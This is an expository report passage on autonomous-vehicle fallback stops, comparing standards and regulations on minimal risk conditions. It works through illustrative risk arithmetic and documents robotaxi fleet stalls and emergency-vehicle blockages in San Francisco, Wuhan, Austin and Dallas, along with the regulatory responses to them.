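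Whether a stop in a live lane counts as a minimal risk condition can depend on how the term is defined. *Minimal risk condition* (2020), from the British standards body BSI, gives two definitions published five months apart. In the January version, the likelihood of a collision "is minimised". The June version, which is close to J3016, requires only that the risk of a crash be reduced. A car that stops in a motorway lane beside an empty hard shoulder would fail the January definition but meet the June one, as long as standing there is less risky than driving on with a broken sensor.

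*When Stopping Fails* (2026) identifies the assumption behind stopping as a safety measure, which is that a vehicle reduces the risk of accidents by reducing its motion. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), a paper on remotely driven cars, does not count stopping without analysing the surroundings as a minimal risk maneuver, and it adds that even a proper maneuver may end with more risk than is acceptable.

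ISO 23793-1 (ISO, 2024), a standard for light vehicles, distinguishes stops in a traffic lane from stops on the road shoulder and sets out principles for choosing between them. It contains control strategies and test procedures for only the two simplest maneuvers, both of which leave the car in its lane. In a straight stop the car only brakes, while in an in-lane stop it also steers to follow the lane. A manufacturer can therefore pass every test in this part of the standard without showing that its car can reach a shoulder.

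UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and hand control back to a driver. If the driver does not respond, the car must slow down inside its lane, normally at no more than 4 m/s², and switch on its hazard lights. This rule suits the first systems approved under the regulation, which could not change lanes. A later amendment allows systems that can change lanes, and these may leave the lane while slowing down.

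UL 4600, an American standard, requires the developer to write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe. Assessors check it against long lists of hazards and can challenge a plan to stop in live traffic, but the standard does not name any place where a vehicle must or must not stop. Since 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act has defined the minimal risk condition for driverless vehicles as a standstill in the safest possible place, with the hazard lights on.

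### The UN regulation on automated driving systems

The newest text covers vehicles without any driver. The UN forum that writes vehicle regulations approved it on June 24, 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The forum passed parallel texts under two treaties, and the texts have different legal effects. Many reports that summer called the text adopted, which is only partly right.

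As of October 2026, draft UN Regulation No. 185 is still pending under the 1958 Agreement, whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. United Nations (2026) notified members on July 30 that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. The United States belongs to the 1998 Agreement, under which the forum's vote was enough to establish the matching global technical regulation. But NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country must then start its own process to write the text into national law, and a country that finds it cannot do so only has to notify the forum in writing.

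The regulation uses the term "mitigated risk condition", which is more modest than "minimal risk condition". It sets out when a vehicle must reach this condition, but not how it gets there or where it ends up. The *ADS guidance and interpretation document* on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks these negotiations, summarises proposed guidance that lists stopping in lane, on the shoulder, beyond a motorway exit and in the nearest parking spot as possible outcomes. In April, the expert group's preparatory talks had led to a recommendation to leave this explanation out because, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the group had not fully explored how vehicles with and without a user ready to take over would differ.

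According to SAE's comments in *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the draft regulation requires a vehicle that leaves its operational design domain to aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules. This is the draft's strongest constraint on where a vehicle stops. But SAE's *ADS* (2026), which covers what manufacturers must report, points out that the draft does not define an unsafe stopping location and does not require a manufacturer to report a vehicle that reached the required condition in one. The draft therefore gives no way to measure whether a vehicle has met the aim.

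Another clause forbids unreasonable disruption to traffic. British guidance on it, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, mostly explains what remains allowed, such as slowing for traffic lights or waiting at a turn. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's co-chair of the expert group told the forum that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on pass-or-fail tests. In practice, a manufacturer and an approval authority will have to agree on which stopping places are acceptable.

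### Comparing the risk of staying and moving

Such an agreement would have to weigh the risk of staying in the lane against the risk of moving, as in this example with illustrative numbers. A driverless car has stopped in a traffic lane, and help is 20 minutes away. In that time, 200 cars pass, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting it. That gives 200 × 0.00001 = 0.002 expected collisions, or one in every 500 such stops. If the car drives to the shoulder instead, the drive adds 0.0005 expected collisions and the wait there adds 0.0002, for a total of 0.0007, about a third of the risk of staying.

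Now suppose that the car stopped because it touched something, and there is a 1% chance that a person is underneath. If it drives on, it will drag that person, which adds 0.01 to the total. The comparison becomes

$$R_{\text{stay}} = n\,q \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{move}} = m + s + p,$$

where $n$ is the number of vehicles that pass, $q$ the chance that each one hits the stopped car, $m$ the risk of the drive, $s$ the risk that remains at the new place, and $p$ the chance that someone is under the car. The last two rows of the table change the place.

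| Situation | Stay for 20 minutes | Drive on |
|---|---|---|
| Busy lane, nobody underneath | 0.0020 | 0.0007 |
| Busy lane, 1% chance of a person underneath | 0.0020 | 0.0107 |
| Quiet street, 20 passing cars, nobody underneath | 0.0002 | 0.0007 |
| Rail track, two trains that each have a 1% chance of hitting the car, 1% chance of a person underneath | 0.0200 | 0.0107 |

Driving on is better on the rail track and in the busy lane with nobody under the vehicle, while staying is better in the other two situations. In the busy lane, staying becomes the better choice once the chance that someone is underneath reaches 0.13%, or about 1 in 770. With nobody underneath, driving to the shoulder is better only if more than 70 cars will pass.

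The car can also wait briefly while someone checks for a trapped person. At ten passing cars a minute, each minute in the lane adds 0.0001 to the risk. If remote staff can rule out a trapped person within a minute, waiting and then driving to the shoulder carries a total risk of 0.0008, much lower than staying for 20 minutes or driving off at once with a 1% chance that someone is trapped. If the check takes longer than 13 minutes, moving to the shoulder is no longer safer than staying in the lane for the full 20. In the Cruise dragging, remote staff connected within seconds, while field staff needed 10 to 15 minutes to arrive.

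The calculation is crude because it gives a scraped bumper and a train collision equal weight and leaves out any further harm to a trapped person while the car stays put. Weighting the events by severity would change the thresholds, probably to favour staying when someone may be under the car and leaving when a train may come.

*Automated vehicles* reaches similar rankings without measured data. A stop in a motorway lane is usually unsafe, so the car has a strong incentive to rejoin traffic or reach the shoulder, which usually carries the least risk. Staying in lane is less dangerous on other roads. The paper warns that trying to improve the car's position can raise the risk. It also warns that its risk levels are illustrative and that better parameters might change their order. The lack of measured data matters because a developer building the comparison into a car would need a value for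 $q$ on each type of road.

A collision-avoidance envelope uses none of these quantities. If the car's list of detected objects does not include the trapped person, then in every row of the table RSS allows the car to stay where it is, or to drive off if the way ahead is clear.

### Single vehicles in junctions and on rail tracks

*Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) uses RSS to study a car that turns across oncoming traffic at a green light and then has to abandon the turn. Stopping as quickly as possible is safe only at some moments, since a car that brakes halfway through the turn can come to rest in the path of an oncoming car. The paper therefore looks for the exact condition under which hard braking avoids a collision. If the analysis were repeated for other maneuvers, the car could choose one whose condition holds at that moment.

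This improves on a checker that always brakes, because it accounts for where the car stops. But the model includes only the turning car and one oncoming car. It leaves out the vehicles behind because their drivers are responsible for keeping their distance. That is a fair way to assign blame, but drivers do run into the back of stopped cars. NHTSA raised this kind of danger in December 2022, when it opened an investigation into Cruise taxis that braked too hard or became immobilised. Its concerns included passengers stranded in live lanes or junctions and other drivers swerving to avoid the taxis.

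The clearest case on rails involved Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. On the morning of January 7, 2026, a nearby resident filmed one of its cars on the light-rail tracks near Central and Southern avenues in south Phoenix with a passenger on board. According to IBTimes UK's *Local Films Daring Escape as Waymo Self-Driving Car Hits Train Tracks* (2026), the car stopped with trains approaching from both directions, the passenger got out and ran, and the car then reversed along the tracks. SlashGear's *Waymo Car Caught On Video Cruising Down Light Rail Tracks* reports that the car continued down the tracks near another train. Nobody was reported hurt.

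An employee of Valley Metro, which runs the trains, saw the car and alerted the control centre, according to Việt Báo's *Hành khách buộc phải thoát khỏi xe tự lái*, a Vietnamese-language report based on American coverage. Northbound and southbound trains exchanged passengers and reversed direction. Valley Metro reported no significant delays and said the situation ended in under 15 minutes. The car had left before the police arrived.

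Waymo told reporters that safety was its top priority but did not explain what had happened or announce a fix. Andrew Maynard, who studies advanced technology at Arizona State University, suggested that construction work and the newly built tracks had confused the car. SlashGear infers that the car's map was out of date, which is plausible but unconfirmed. It is also unclear whether the car stopped as a deliberate fallback or because its planner could not find a way forward.

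An RSS checker would have done little in either case. A stationary car already meets the basic rules and has to take evasive action only once the other party breaks them. By then, a train may be too close. At an ordinary service braking rate of 1.3 m/s², a light-rail train needs about 87 m to stop from 15 m/s, while a car braking at 4 m/s² needs 28 m. A checker that applied the car's braking rate to the train would classify a 50 m gap as safe even though the train could not stop in time.

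Even with better braking figures, the car would stop on the tracks. Human drivers follow a simpler rule of not entering a crossing until there is room to leave it on the far side. A car can follow that rule only if its map or cameras identify the tracks, and it has to apply the rule before it reaches them. A checker designed to intervene when a distance becomes unsafe therefore acts too late.

### Fleets that stop together

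On the evening of August 11, 2023, a day after California regulators let Cruise charge for driverless rides at all hours across San Francisco, about ten of its taxis stopped in the streets of the North Beach district. Local press reported that the blockage lasted about 15 minutes. Cruise said a large music festival on the other side of the city had overloaded the mobile network and delayed the connection to its vehicles. The cars were all waiting for help over that same network, and none had broken down.

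The San Francisco power cut of Saturday, December 20, 2025 was far larger. It began at about 1:09 p.m. and affected about 130,000 electricity customers, some 21,000 of whom still had no power on Sunday morning (ThaiCERT, *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Service After Power Outage in San Francisco*, 2025). Traffic lights went dark at major junctions. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, reported that videos showed several Waymo cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

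According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but occasionally asks remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo had introduced these requests as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked well in smaller outages. On that Saturday, the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and the requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Some cars waited so long that they added to the congestion.

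A sensible precaution can fail this abruptly because a backlog builds once requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive five, so every car gets an immediate answer. If the outage raises the rate to 30 a minute, the backlog grows by ten every minute. After an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and a car that sends a new one waits half an hour for a reply. Stopped cars may also block others, which then send their own requests. This is a functional insufficiency because nothing has broken in any vehicle, and it appears only when many cars need help at once.

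Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, and warns that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could be in the way after an earthquake, flood or fire. Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog and does not mention the network. Its account omits how many cars stalled and for how long, so outsiders cannot tell how much each cause contributed.

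Waymo paused its service during the outage, directed its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. It then began updating its fleet with information about regional outages so that cars would cross dark junctions more decisively. It also promised better emergency plans and more training for first responders. The software change should shorten the queue of requests in the next power outage because fewer cars will send them, but it would not help if something other than dark traffic lights caused the requests.

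### The Apollo Go standstill in Wuhan

In Wuhan, the cause was apparently the connection itself. The Chinese internet company Baidu runs more than 1,000 fully driverless taxis there under the name Apollo Go. According to the traffic police's statement, reported in *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026), police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. on March 31, 2026, of taxis that had stopped and would not move. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* cites a Reuters report of at least 100 cars halted in the middle of the road. The police mentioned only a "system failure".

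凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a column on a Chinese news site written 100 days after the stoppage, gives the most detailed explanation. According to the column, 80 to 100 cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered their "minimal risk" strategy, and they stopped where they were, some of them on Wuhan's ring roads. This is a commentator's account, not Baidu's, but it fits the facts, since separate faults are unlikely to have stopped so many cars on one evening.

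Sources disagree on how badly the passengers fared. Reuters reported that the doors could be opened but that some people were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. Spooky writes that others could not open the doors and that some sat there for up to 90 minutes. The Chinese column describes one passenger who was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours and got no useful help from the emergency button. Key4biz's Italian report *Robotaxi Baidu in panne e passeggeri intrappolati nel traffico di Wuhan* says passengers got out safely after pressing the button.

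Police reported no injuries, according to the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu. But the Chinese column and Key4biz both report rear-end collisions, which Key4biz says happened even though the taxis had their hazard lights on. The junction model leaves out these collisions.

They also allow a rough check on the figure of 1 in 100,000 used earlier. If 100 taxis each stood for an hour on a busy road and 20 vehicles a minute approached each one, there were 120,000 approaches, which gives 1.2 expected collisions at that rate. The column reports several, so the assumed risk is about right or somewhat too low for a ring road at night. Nobody has published the real traffic counts or the length of each stop, so the check cannot be more precise.

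Apollo Go suspended its service in Wuhan on April 1. On July 9, most of the cars were still under covers in remote car parks. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reported on July 23 that China was again authorising robotaxis after a suspension of several months.

On June 16, Chinese regulators also completed the final draft of a mandatory national standard for automated driving systems. When communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, the vehicle's own system must carry out a reasonable control strategy without passing the problem to remote staff. This addresses the Wuhan failure more directly than Waymo's update addresses a lost connection, because it covers any cause that cuts a car off. How far it helps depends on what counts as "reasonable", since a car can also stop in the middle of a ring road without remote help.

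### Why a check in each vehicle misses a shared cause

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company runs 1,000 taxis and that each stalls by itself once in 1,000 hours on average. The company can expect one stall an hour. If the stalls are independent, the chance of ten or more in the same hour is about one in nine million. If a network failure also stops the whole fleet once in 10,000 hours, each car's stall rate rises only from 10 to 11 per 10,000 hours. But the entire fleet now stops at once about every 14 months of round-the-clock service, which independent faults would practically never cause.

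An engineer who looks only at one car's record sees a 10% rise, which could easily pass as noise. The car's onboard check reveals even less, because it compares the car with its neighbours, and each taxi in North Beach or Wuhan could have stood at a proper distance from everything around it. Stopping may even have been the right decision for each car considered alone, since a driverless car without a connection cannot get help if it encounters something it cannot interpret.

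A fleet's cars run the same software and depend on the same network and remote staff, so whatever makes one car stop in a dangerous place is likely to stop many. Adding a second checker to each car would not change this. ISO 26262 requires independence between components inside one vehicle, not between vehicles.

The harm also grows faster than the number of stopped cars. Drivers can get around one stopped taxi, but several stopped at neighbouring junctions can close a district to traffic, including ambulances. Stanford CIS noted that images from the December power cut showed some robotaxis blocking others. Staff may then have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the remote assistance system handles each car separately.

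Only the operator can notice a mass stall as it develops. Its control centre could count stopped cars and unanswered requests, and order the rest of the fleet to park while those cars can still be reached. Waymo did this on December 20, but only after congestion had built up. Regulators could require operators to park their fleets once these counts reach a threshold set in advance.

The UN regulation does not yet settle the matter. It provides for the approval of vehicles and requires monitoring in service, but SAE's reading of the reporting rule would exempt a car that reached its mitigated risk condition in a live lane. On that reading, a hundred such cars would not trigger a report under that rule unless something else, such as a collision, did. The expert group has listed remote assistance and connectivity as topics for later work, and GlobalAutoRegs gives January 2029 as the deadline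 for its final proposals.

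## Blocking fire engines and ambulances

A stopped robotaxi may delay other drivers by a few minutes, but if it blocks an ambulance, the same delay can be far more harmful to a patient. *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders*, a presentation by San Francisco officials to California's regulators, noted that a fire can double in size in one minute (Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues, 2023). At that pace, a crew delayed two minutes by a robotaxi arrives at a fire four times as large.

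### San Francisco's reports, 2022 and 2023

San Francisco fire officers recorded these encounters in internal *Unusual Occurrence* reports. The first report in the published file on driverless cars is from April 2022, when an engine on its way to a fire at 4:06 a.m. met a garbage truck standing in its lane. The engine would normally have gone around it, but a Cruise car with nobody at the wheel drove up in the opposite lane and stopped beside the truck. The engine could not move until the garbage collector saw what the crew needed, ran back and drove the truck away.

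By August 8, 2023, the department had filed 55 such reports, according to Mission Local (2023), a San Francisco news site. Press reports later that year put the total at 74. The radio station KALW (2023) reported that the 55 covered the previous six months, while an earlier Mission Local article gave the period as "the past year and change". The longer period fits better, because the file contains reports from 2022, and Jeanine Nicholson, then the fire chief, and colleagues counted about 50 for 2023 alone, or one every four or five days. Nicholson said that five had come in a single week.

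Many of the reports concern cars that drove over hoses or into fire scenes. The table lists seven from 2023 in which the main problem was that the car was in the way.

| Date | What the car did | Time to clear | How the blockage ended | Recorded consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 21 | Waymo car turned across the path of a fire commander's vehicle and stopped | About 1 minute | The car drove on by itself | None (cancelled call) |
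| April 16 | Cruise car blocked an engine that was bringing water to a fire | Not recorded | Crews improvised | None (false alarm) |
| April 25 | Waymo car stopped 10 feet (3 m) in front of a ladder truck in a single-lane street | Did not clear | The truck backed out | Not recorded |
| May 4 | Driverless car blocked a fire truck inside its station | Not recorded | The car left once the crew began backing up | None (cancelled call) |
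| June 5 | Waymo car blocked an engine inside its station | Over 2 minutes | A Waymo employee got it moving | Delay to an urgent call |
| June 7 | Waymo car blocked the same engine again | Over 8 minutes | Manual mode, after remote contact | Not recorded |
| July 14 | Cruise car occupied both places where a ladder truck could set up at a burning, occupied apartment building | Over 30 seconds | The car did not move while the truck waited | Not recorded |

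Contacting the company did not always get the car moved. On April 25, the truck's officer told a remote Waymo employee to send the car into the driveway beside it. The employee said they understood, but the car did not move. Nicholson and colleagues report that when the city reviewed sample incidents with Cruise and Waymo, both companies cited errors by their remote staff.

The forms rarely record how a call ended, so they are better evidence of delay than of injury. Firehouse's *San Francisco Chief Irked with Robotaxis Tangling with Firefighters* describes two blocked station driveways that forced another firehouse to send the ambulance. The most serious allegation came later in August 2023, when fire department staff reported that two stopped Cruise taxis had delayed an ambulance carrying a pedestrian who later died. Cruise disputed this and said its video showed room to pass.

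### The collision with a fire truck

On August 17, 2023, a Cruise taxi carrying a passenger entered a junction on a green light and collided with a fire truck on an emergency run. The passenger went to hospital. Greg Dieterich, a Cruise manager, wrote that the truck had moved into the oncoming lane to get past a red light, and that the taxi had braked but could not avoid the collision. Fortune (2023) considered this a weak excuse, because emergency vehicles may break ordinary traffic laws on the way to a call and the industry had worried about this for years.

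An envelope can represent part of this hazard, since the two vehicles were about to collide. RSS gives priority to the car with the green light, so a taxi following RSS would have prepared to stop only once it was clear that the truck would not stop. Developers could reverse the priority whenever an emergency vehicle approaches with its siren on. The taxi would then have to be able to stop short of the truck's path, as it would for any vehicle with right of way.

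The taxi would also have to detect the truck in time. If both vehicles approach at 25 mph (11.2 m/s) and the building at the corner stands 10 m back from the middle of each street, the taxi can't see the truck until each is 20 m from the point where their paths cross. With the example values from the RSS formula, the taxi needs 26 m to stop. If it holds its speed for half a second and then brakes at 8 m/s², it needs about 13 m. It can therefore avoid the truck, but only by braking harder than the formula's minimum. Hearing the siren before the truck came into view would give it more time.

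These numbers are invented, and a truck in the wrong lane changes the geometry. But the calculation uses only positions, speeds and braking rates. If the taxi had stopped in time and then stayed in front of the truck, the outcome would have counted as safe under the same envelope.

### Ambulances in the blackout and in Austin

The longest ambulance delay that officials attributed to robotaxis came during San Francisco's power cut of December 20, 2025, when much of Waymo's fleet stalled. At a city hearing on the blackout, summarised by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, officials said at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on the way to two fires, including the one at the electricity company that caused the outage. Waymo apologised and said that a surge in requests for remote assistance had also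 slowed its responses on the hotline for emergency crews. The summary does not include the patient's outcome or who moved the cars.

The best-documented case took place in Austin, Texas, on March 1, 2026. Shortly before 2 a.m., a shooting near a bar on West Sixth Street left four people dead, including the gunman. A Waymo car picking up a passenger nearby tried to make a U-turn and stopped sideways across the street, with an ambulance behind it. According to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026), a police officer arrived about 30 seconds into a bystander's video and scanned a QR code on the car to reach Waymo. He was in the front seat about 30 seconds later. He took nearly another minute, while in contact with Waymo, to switch off the automated driving and move the car into a parking garage. Waymo said the whole episode lasted under three minutes.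 Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos* reports that the ambulance reversed and took another street instead of waiting.

Waymo told CBS News (*Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies*) that the car had immediately begun the U-turn to clear the way. That may well be true, but a car halfway through a U-turn takes up more of the street's width than one in its lane.

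Robert Luckritz, the chief of the county's emergency medical service, told CBS News that crews had reached the scene within 57 seconds and that he did not believe the blockage had affected any patient. But that was the arrival time of the first crews. According to The Austin Chronicle, an ambulance commander told city councillors in April that the car had blocked the ambulance about eight minutes later. The early arrival of other crews can make the delay less important, but it does not show that the delay had no effect on the blocked ambulance's patients.

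The same testimony described a second blockage, which got far less attention but held up more ambulances, and for longer, than the car in the video. Firefighters had set up a corridor for ambulances and found four or five Waymo cars stacked at Sixth and Guadalupe streets, with ambulances backing up behind them. Police and firefighters waved the cars on for several minutes, through several cycles of the traffic light, but the cars moved only after somebody contacted Waymo's remote staff.

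In Dallas, a deputy constable had to drive an empty Waymo car out of the way of crews responding to a fatal gas explosion at an apartment building (DeLatte, 2026, *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*). Then on September 14, a hotel guest in Austin filmed an empty Waymo car in a slow standoff with a fire engine that was trying to turn into the hotel's driveway. The car-news site AutoSpies does not say how long the standoff lasted and reports no injury.

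### Why yielding is hard to check

A driver who hears a siren has to work out where it is coming from, which way the crew wants to go and where the car can move to leave room, none of which is needed for a distance check.

A car can estimate a siren's direction from the difference in the sound's arrival time at two microphones. For microphones a distance $s$ apart on the left and right of the roof, the difference is

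$$\Delta t = \frac{s\,\sin\theta}{c},$$

where $\theta$ is the angle of the siren from straight ahead and $c$ is the speed of sound, about 343 m/s. With $s = 1.5$ m, a siren 30° to the right of straight ahead reaches the right microphone 2.2 milliseconds before the left one. So does a siren 30° to the right of straight behind, and the car should respond quite differently to the two. A third microphone further forward or back settles that, but echoes are harder. In a street lined with tall buildings, the loudest sound may arrive from a wall while the engine itself is still around the corner.

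Even a fire truck's exact position does not show the crew's route. On July 14, 2023, the ladder truck needed one of two particular spots beside the building, and the Cruise car blocked both. On May 4, the car outside the station left as soon as the crew gave up and began to reverse. The report gives no reason, but the car may have been waiting for the fire truck to go first, which the truck could not do.

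RSS would not have resolved the standoff of April 25. The Waymo taxi stopped with 10 feet to spare and satisfied the rule for head-on meetings by staying there. One vehicle had to reverse, and nothing in the formula determines that it should be the taxi.

Making room can also mean breaking a traffic rule. A fire officer who read the April 2022 report added a note about a scenario he had long imagined, in which two driverless cars sit side by side at a red light with a fire engine behind them and neither crosses the line. Human drivers often creep forward into the junction to let an engine through. A checker that treats the red light as a hard limit would forbid this. If it instead dropped the limit whenever it detected a siren, a false alarm would let cars into cross traffic. The checker would need to confirm that the siren is real, that the engine is behind the car, and that the junction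 is clear.

Engineers can write part of the duty as a geometric check. A fire engine is about 2.5 m wide and needs perhaps 3 m to pass. If 6 m of road is free between the parked cars, a taxi 2 m wide that pulls tight to one side leaves 4 m. If it stops in the middle, it leaves 2 m on each side, and the fire engine can't pass. A check that always required a 3 m passage past the taxi would have flagged both the car in the Austin video and the Cruise car beside the garbage truck. It would be useless on a street with a single free lane, and it would not have accounted for the ladder truck's parking spot.

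The car also needs a way to clear a blockage once the checker detects it. A checker usually falls back on braking, but a car already stopped in the way has to move. Designers must therefore create a trusted maneuver for getting out of the way and prove that it does not hit a firefighter on foot.

### NHTSA's letter of July 2026

By the spring of 2026, emergency officials in San Francisco and Austin thought that matters were getting worse. They met NHTSA privately, and *Wired* reported on the discussion. According to Jalopnik's summary, *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse*, Mary Ellen Carroll, head of San Francisco's emergency management department, told the agency that the city was seeing "backsliding" in things that had improved. The summary mistakenly places the Austin shooting in San Francisco. Officials said that reaching a person at Waymo could take up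 to three minutes. One caller in San Francisco had waited 53 minutes on the hotline. HotHardware's *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances* lists other complaints, including cars that froze on active roads and blocked the doors of fire stations.

None of this came with a rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether each car behaved worse or there were just more cars. Carroll, however, was complaining specifically that old faults had returned. That is a realistic risk with learned driving systems, because retraining can improve one behavior and damage another.

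On July 8, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to all developers of driverless systems. His letter described a "clear pattern" of cars interfering with emergency crews, including some that blocked ambulances and firefighters or did not respond to flashing lights, flares and smoke (NHTSA, 2026). Morrison wrote that a car that cannot detect such situations and respond properly has a functional insufficiency, and that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'" He asked developers to focus resources on the problem immediately and promised meetings by the end of the month to hear their solutions.

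The wording matters because developers have often used "edge case" for events too unusual to design for, as Cruise's chief executive did after the dragging. Emergency runs are not that unusual. Nicholson and colleagues reported that San Francisco's busiest engine gets about 9,100 calls a year, or 25 a day. However, Morrison did not call the problem a safety defect, the finding that lets NHTSA order a recall.

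The letter has no legal force of its own. Fischer (2026) points out in *Green Lights and Red Flags*, an analysis for the law firm Holland & Knight, that the letter names no company and sets no performance standard. NHTSA's announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, paired the warning with a list of rules that the agency had relaxed.

On July 30, NHTSA opened a public docket for its first new federal guidance since 2017, and the topics include interactions with emergency crews. It also announced a three-year, $5 million partnership with an SAE affiliate to develop a national performance standard. In the same package, it allowed Zoox, a robotaxi company, to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. Fischer's summary of the package includes no finding against any developer and no deadline for fixing the problem that Morrison had called unacceptable three weeks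 earlier.

Waymo's replies have mostly concerned particular incidents. It sent nobody to the Austin council's meeting on April 29, but it told Texas Public Radio, for *Austin first responders highlight concerns with self-driving vehicles during emergencies* (2026), that it had given officials a detailed, confidential account of the March 1 incident and would improve its emergency procedures. That may help Austin's officials, but outsiders cannot check whether the changes address the cause. Waymo told the news site SFGate that responders had asked for the ability to move its cars and that it did not want to make their help the default.

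### Faster answers and geofences

California now requires robotaxi companies to answer emergency workers' calls within 30 seconds and to clear their cars from an emergency area within two minutes of an official order. Representative Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, has proposed the same limits nationally. Pho (2026), in *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*, notes that Mullin's bill would solve the problem "on paper". According to Fischer, the bill would require a hotline within 90 days of enactment, let authorities close an area to driverless cars for up to 72 hours, and give NHTSA two years to write minimum performance standards. Companies that did not comply would face civil penalties.

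The 30-second rule would have changed little on March 1, because the officer was in the driver's seat about 30 seconds after he reached the car, and most of the remaining time was spent switching off the automated driving and moving the car. On April 25, 2023, the Waymo employee was already on the intercom, but the car still did not move. The rule addresses delays in answering, such as the 53 minutes one caller spent on hold. To meet it in a blackout, a company needs spare staff. Axios reports that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty for more than 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, and only some of them specialise in dealing with police and collisions.

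The two-minute rule works through a geofence, an area on the digital map that the company orders its cars to leave or avoid. Austin already expected companies to draw one with a radius of about 1,000 feet (305 m) around a major emergency. On March 1, Waymo's was late and much smaller, according to the ambulance commander. A car at the center of a geofence with a 1,000-foot radius needs 68 seconds to drive out at 10 mph if nothing is in its way. One long red light or a street full of people leaving bars would make it miss the two-minute limit, and it may meet the arriving ambulances on its way out.

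Timing also depends on the dispatcher. If an engine arrives four minutes after the call, the order has to go out within the first two minutes, when dispatchers have the most to do. On March 1, the first ambulance blockage came late enough that a prompt order could have helped.

A geofence around an emergency also does not keep the road leading there clear. Of the seven San Francisco blockages in the table, two were at or near a reported fire. Two more happened on the way, where the car itself has to yield. The other three were at station doors, and these are easier to prevent because station locations are fixed. California law already forbids stopping within 15 feet (4.6 m) of a fire station driveway, so a company can mark the area on its map and use a simple checker to keep the car from stopping there. The car has to check that it can leave on the far side before it enters the area, as at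 a rail crossing.

### Penalties and the Texas rules

Human drivers in California who do not yield to an emergency vehicle pay a $490 fine and get a point on their license. Nicholson and colleagues argued in 2023 that violations should also count against a robotaxi company's permission to operate. In July 2026, a San Francisco supervisor called for fines on companies whose cars get in the way, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026). The amount matters because a fine that worries a driver is negligible to a company with thousands of cars.

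Texas relies on permits. A 2017 state law stops cities from making their own rules for driverless cars, so Austin could not have required the 1,000-foot geofence by ordinance. Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025, requires companies to get authorization from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which can investigate them and suspend or revoke their authorization. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reported in June that new regulations would require licensing and emergency response plans.

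A plan alone would not have helped on March 1. Waymo already had a guide for emergency crews, a QR code on the car and an expected geofence, and the officer followed the procedure. Nicholson and colleagues had warned regulators three years earlier that they worried most about the difference between the plans and what the cars did on the street. The power to suspend a company gives Texas more leverage, if the state uses it and gets the data it needs to judge the company's performance.

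### Training for emergency crews

Waymo told California regulators in 2023 that it had trained 2,500 emergency workers, including more than 900 in San Francisco's police and fire departments. Officials in San Antonio told The Texas Tribune (2026) that their crews had quick-reference guides for unresponsive cars, while Dallas was still working out its protocols.

The Austin officer's two minutes are probably close to the best that training can achieve, and he still spent them on an empty taxi during a mass shooting. A TechCrunch investigation, cited in TNW's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*, found at least six incidents through March in which emergency workers had to take control of Waymo cars. Carroll told a San Francisco hearing that her colleagues were becoming "a default roadside assistance", and Supervisor Bilal Mahmood complained that Waymo's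 answer was to train them to do it better.

San Francisco's officials had also objected that each company ran its own training, with no common standard. They added that a traffic officer cannot safely leave a junction to talk to a remote operator about one car. Nicholson and colleagues wanted the companies to train their cars and remote staff instead, and emergency crews to test the improvements.

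Crews can't use the remedy that worked in Austin and Dallas on cars without a steering wheel or pedals. TNW reports that federal proposals would make it easier for companies like Tesla and Zoox to build such cars. Austin's crews recently trained for Tesla's Cybercab, which *Austin first responders train to handle Tesla Cybercabs as severe weather approaches* (Leh, 2026) describes as a new tactical challenge. If such a car freezes and the company cannot move it remotely, the crew may have to push or tow it.

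### What the counts leave out

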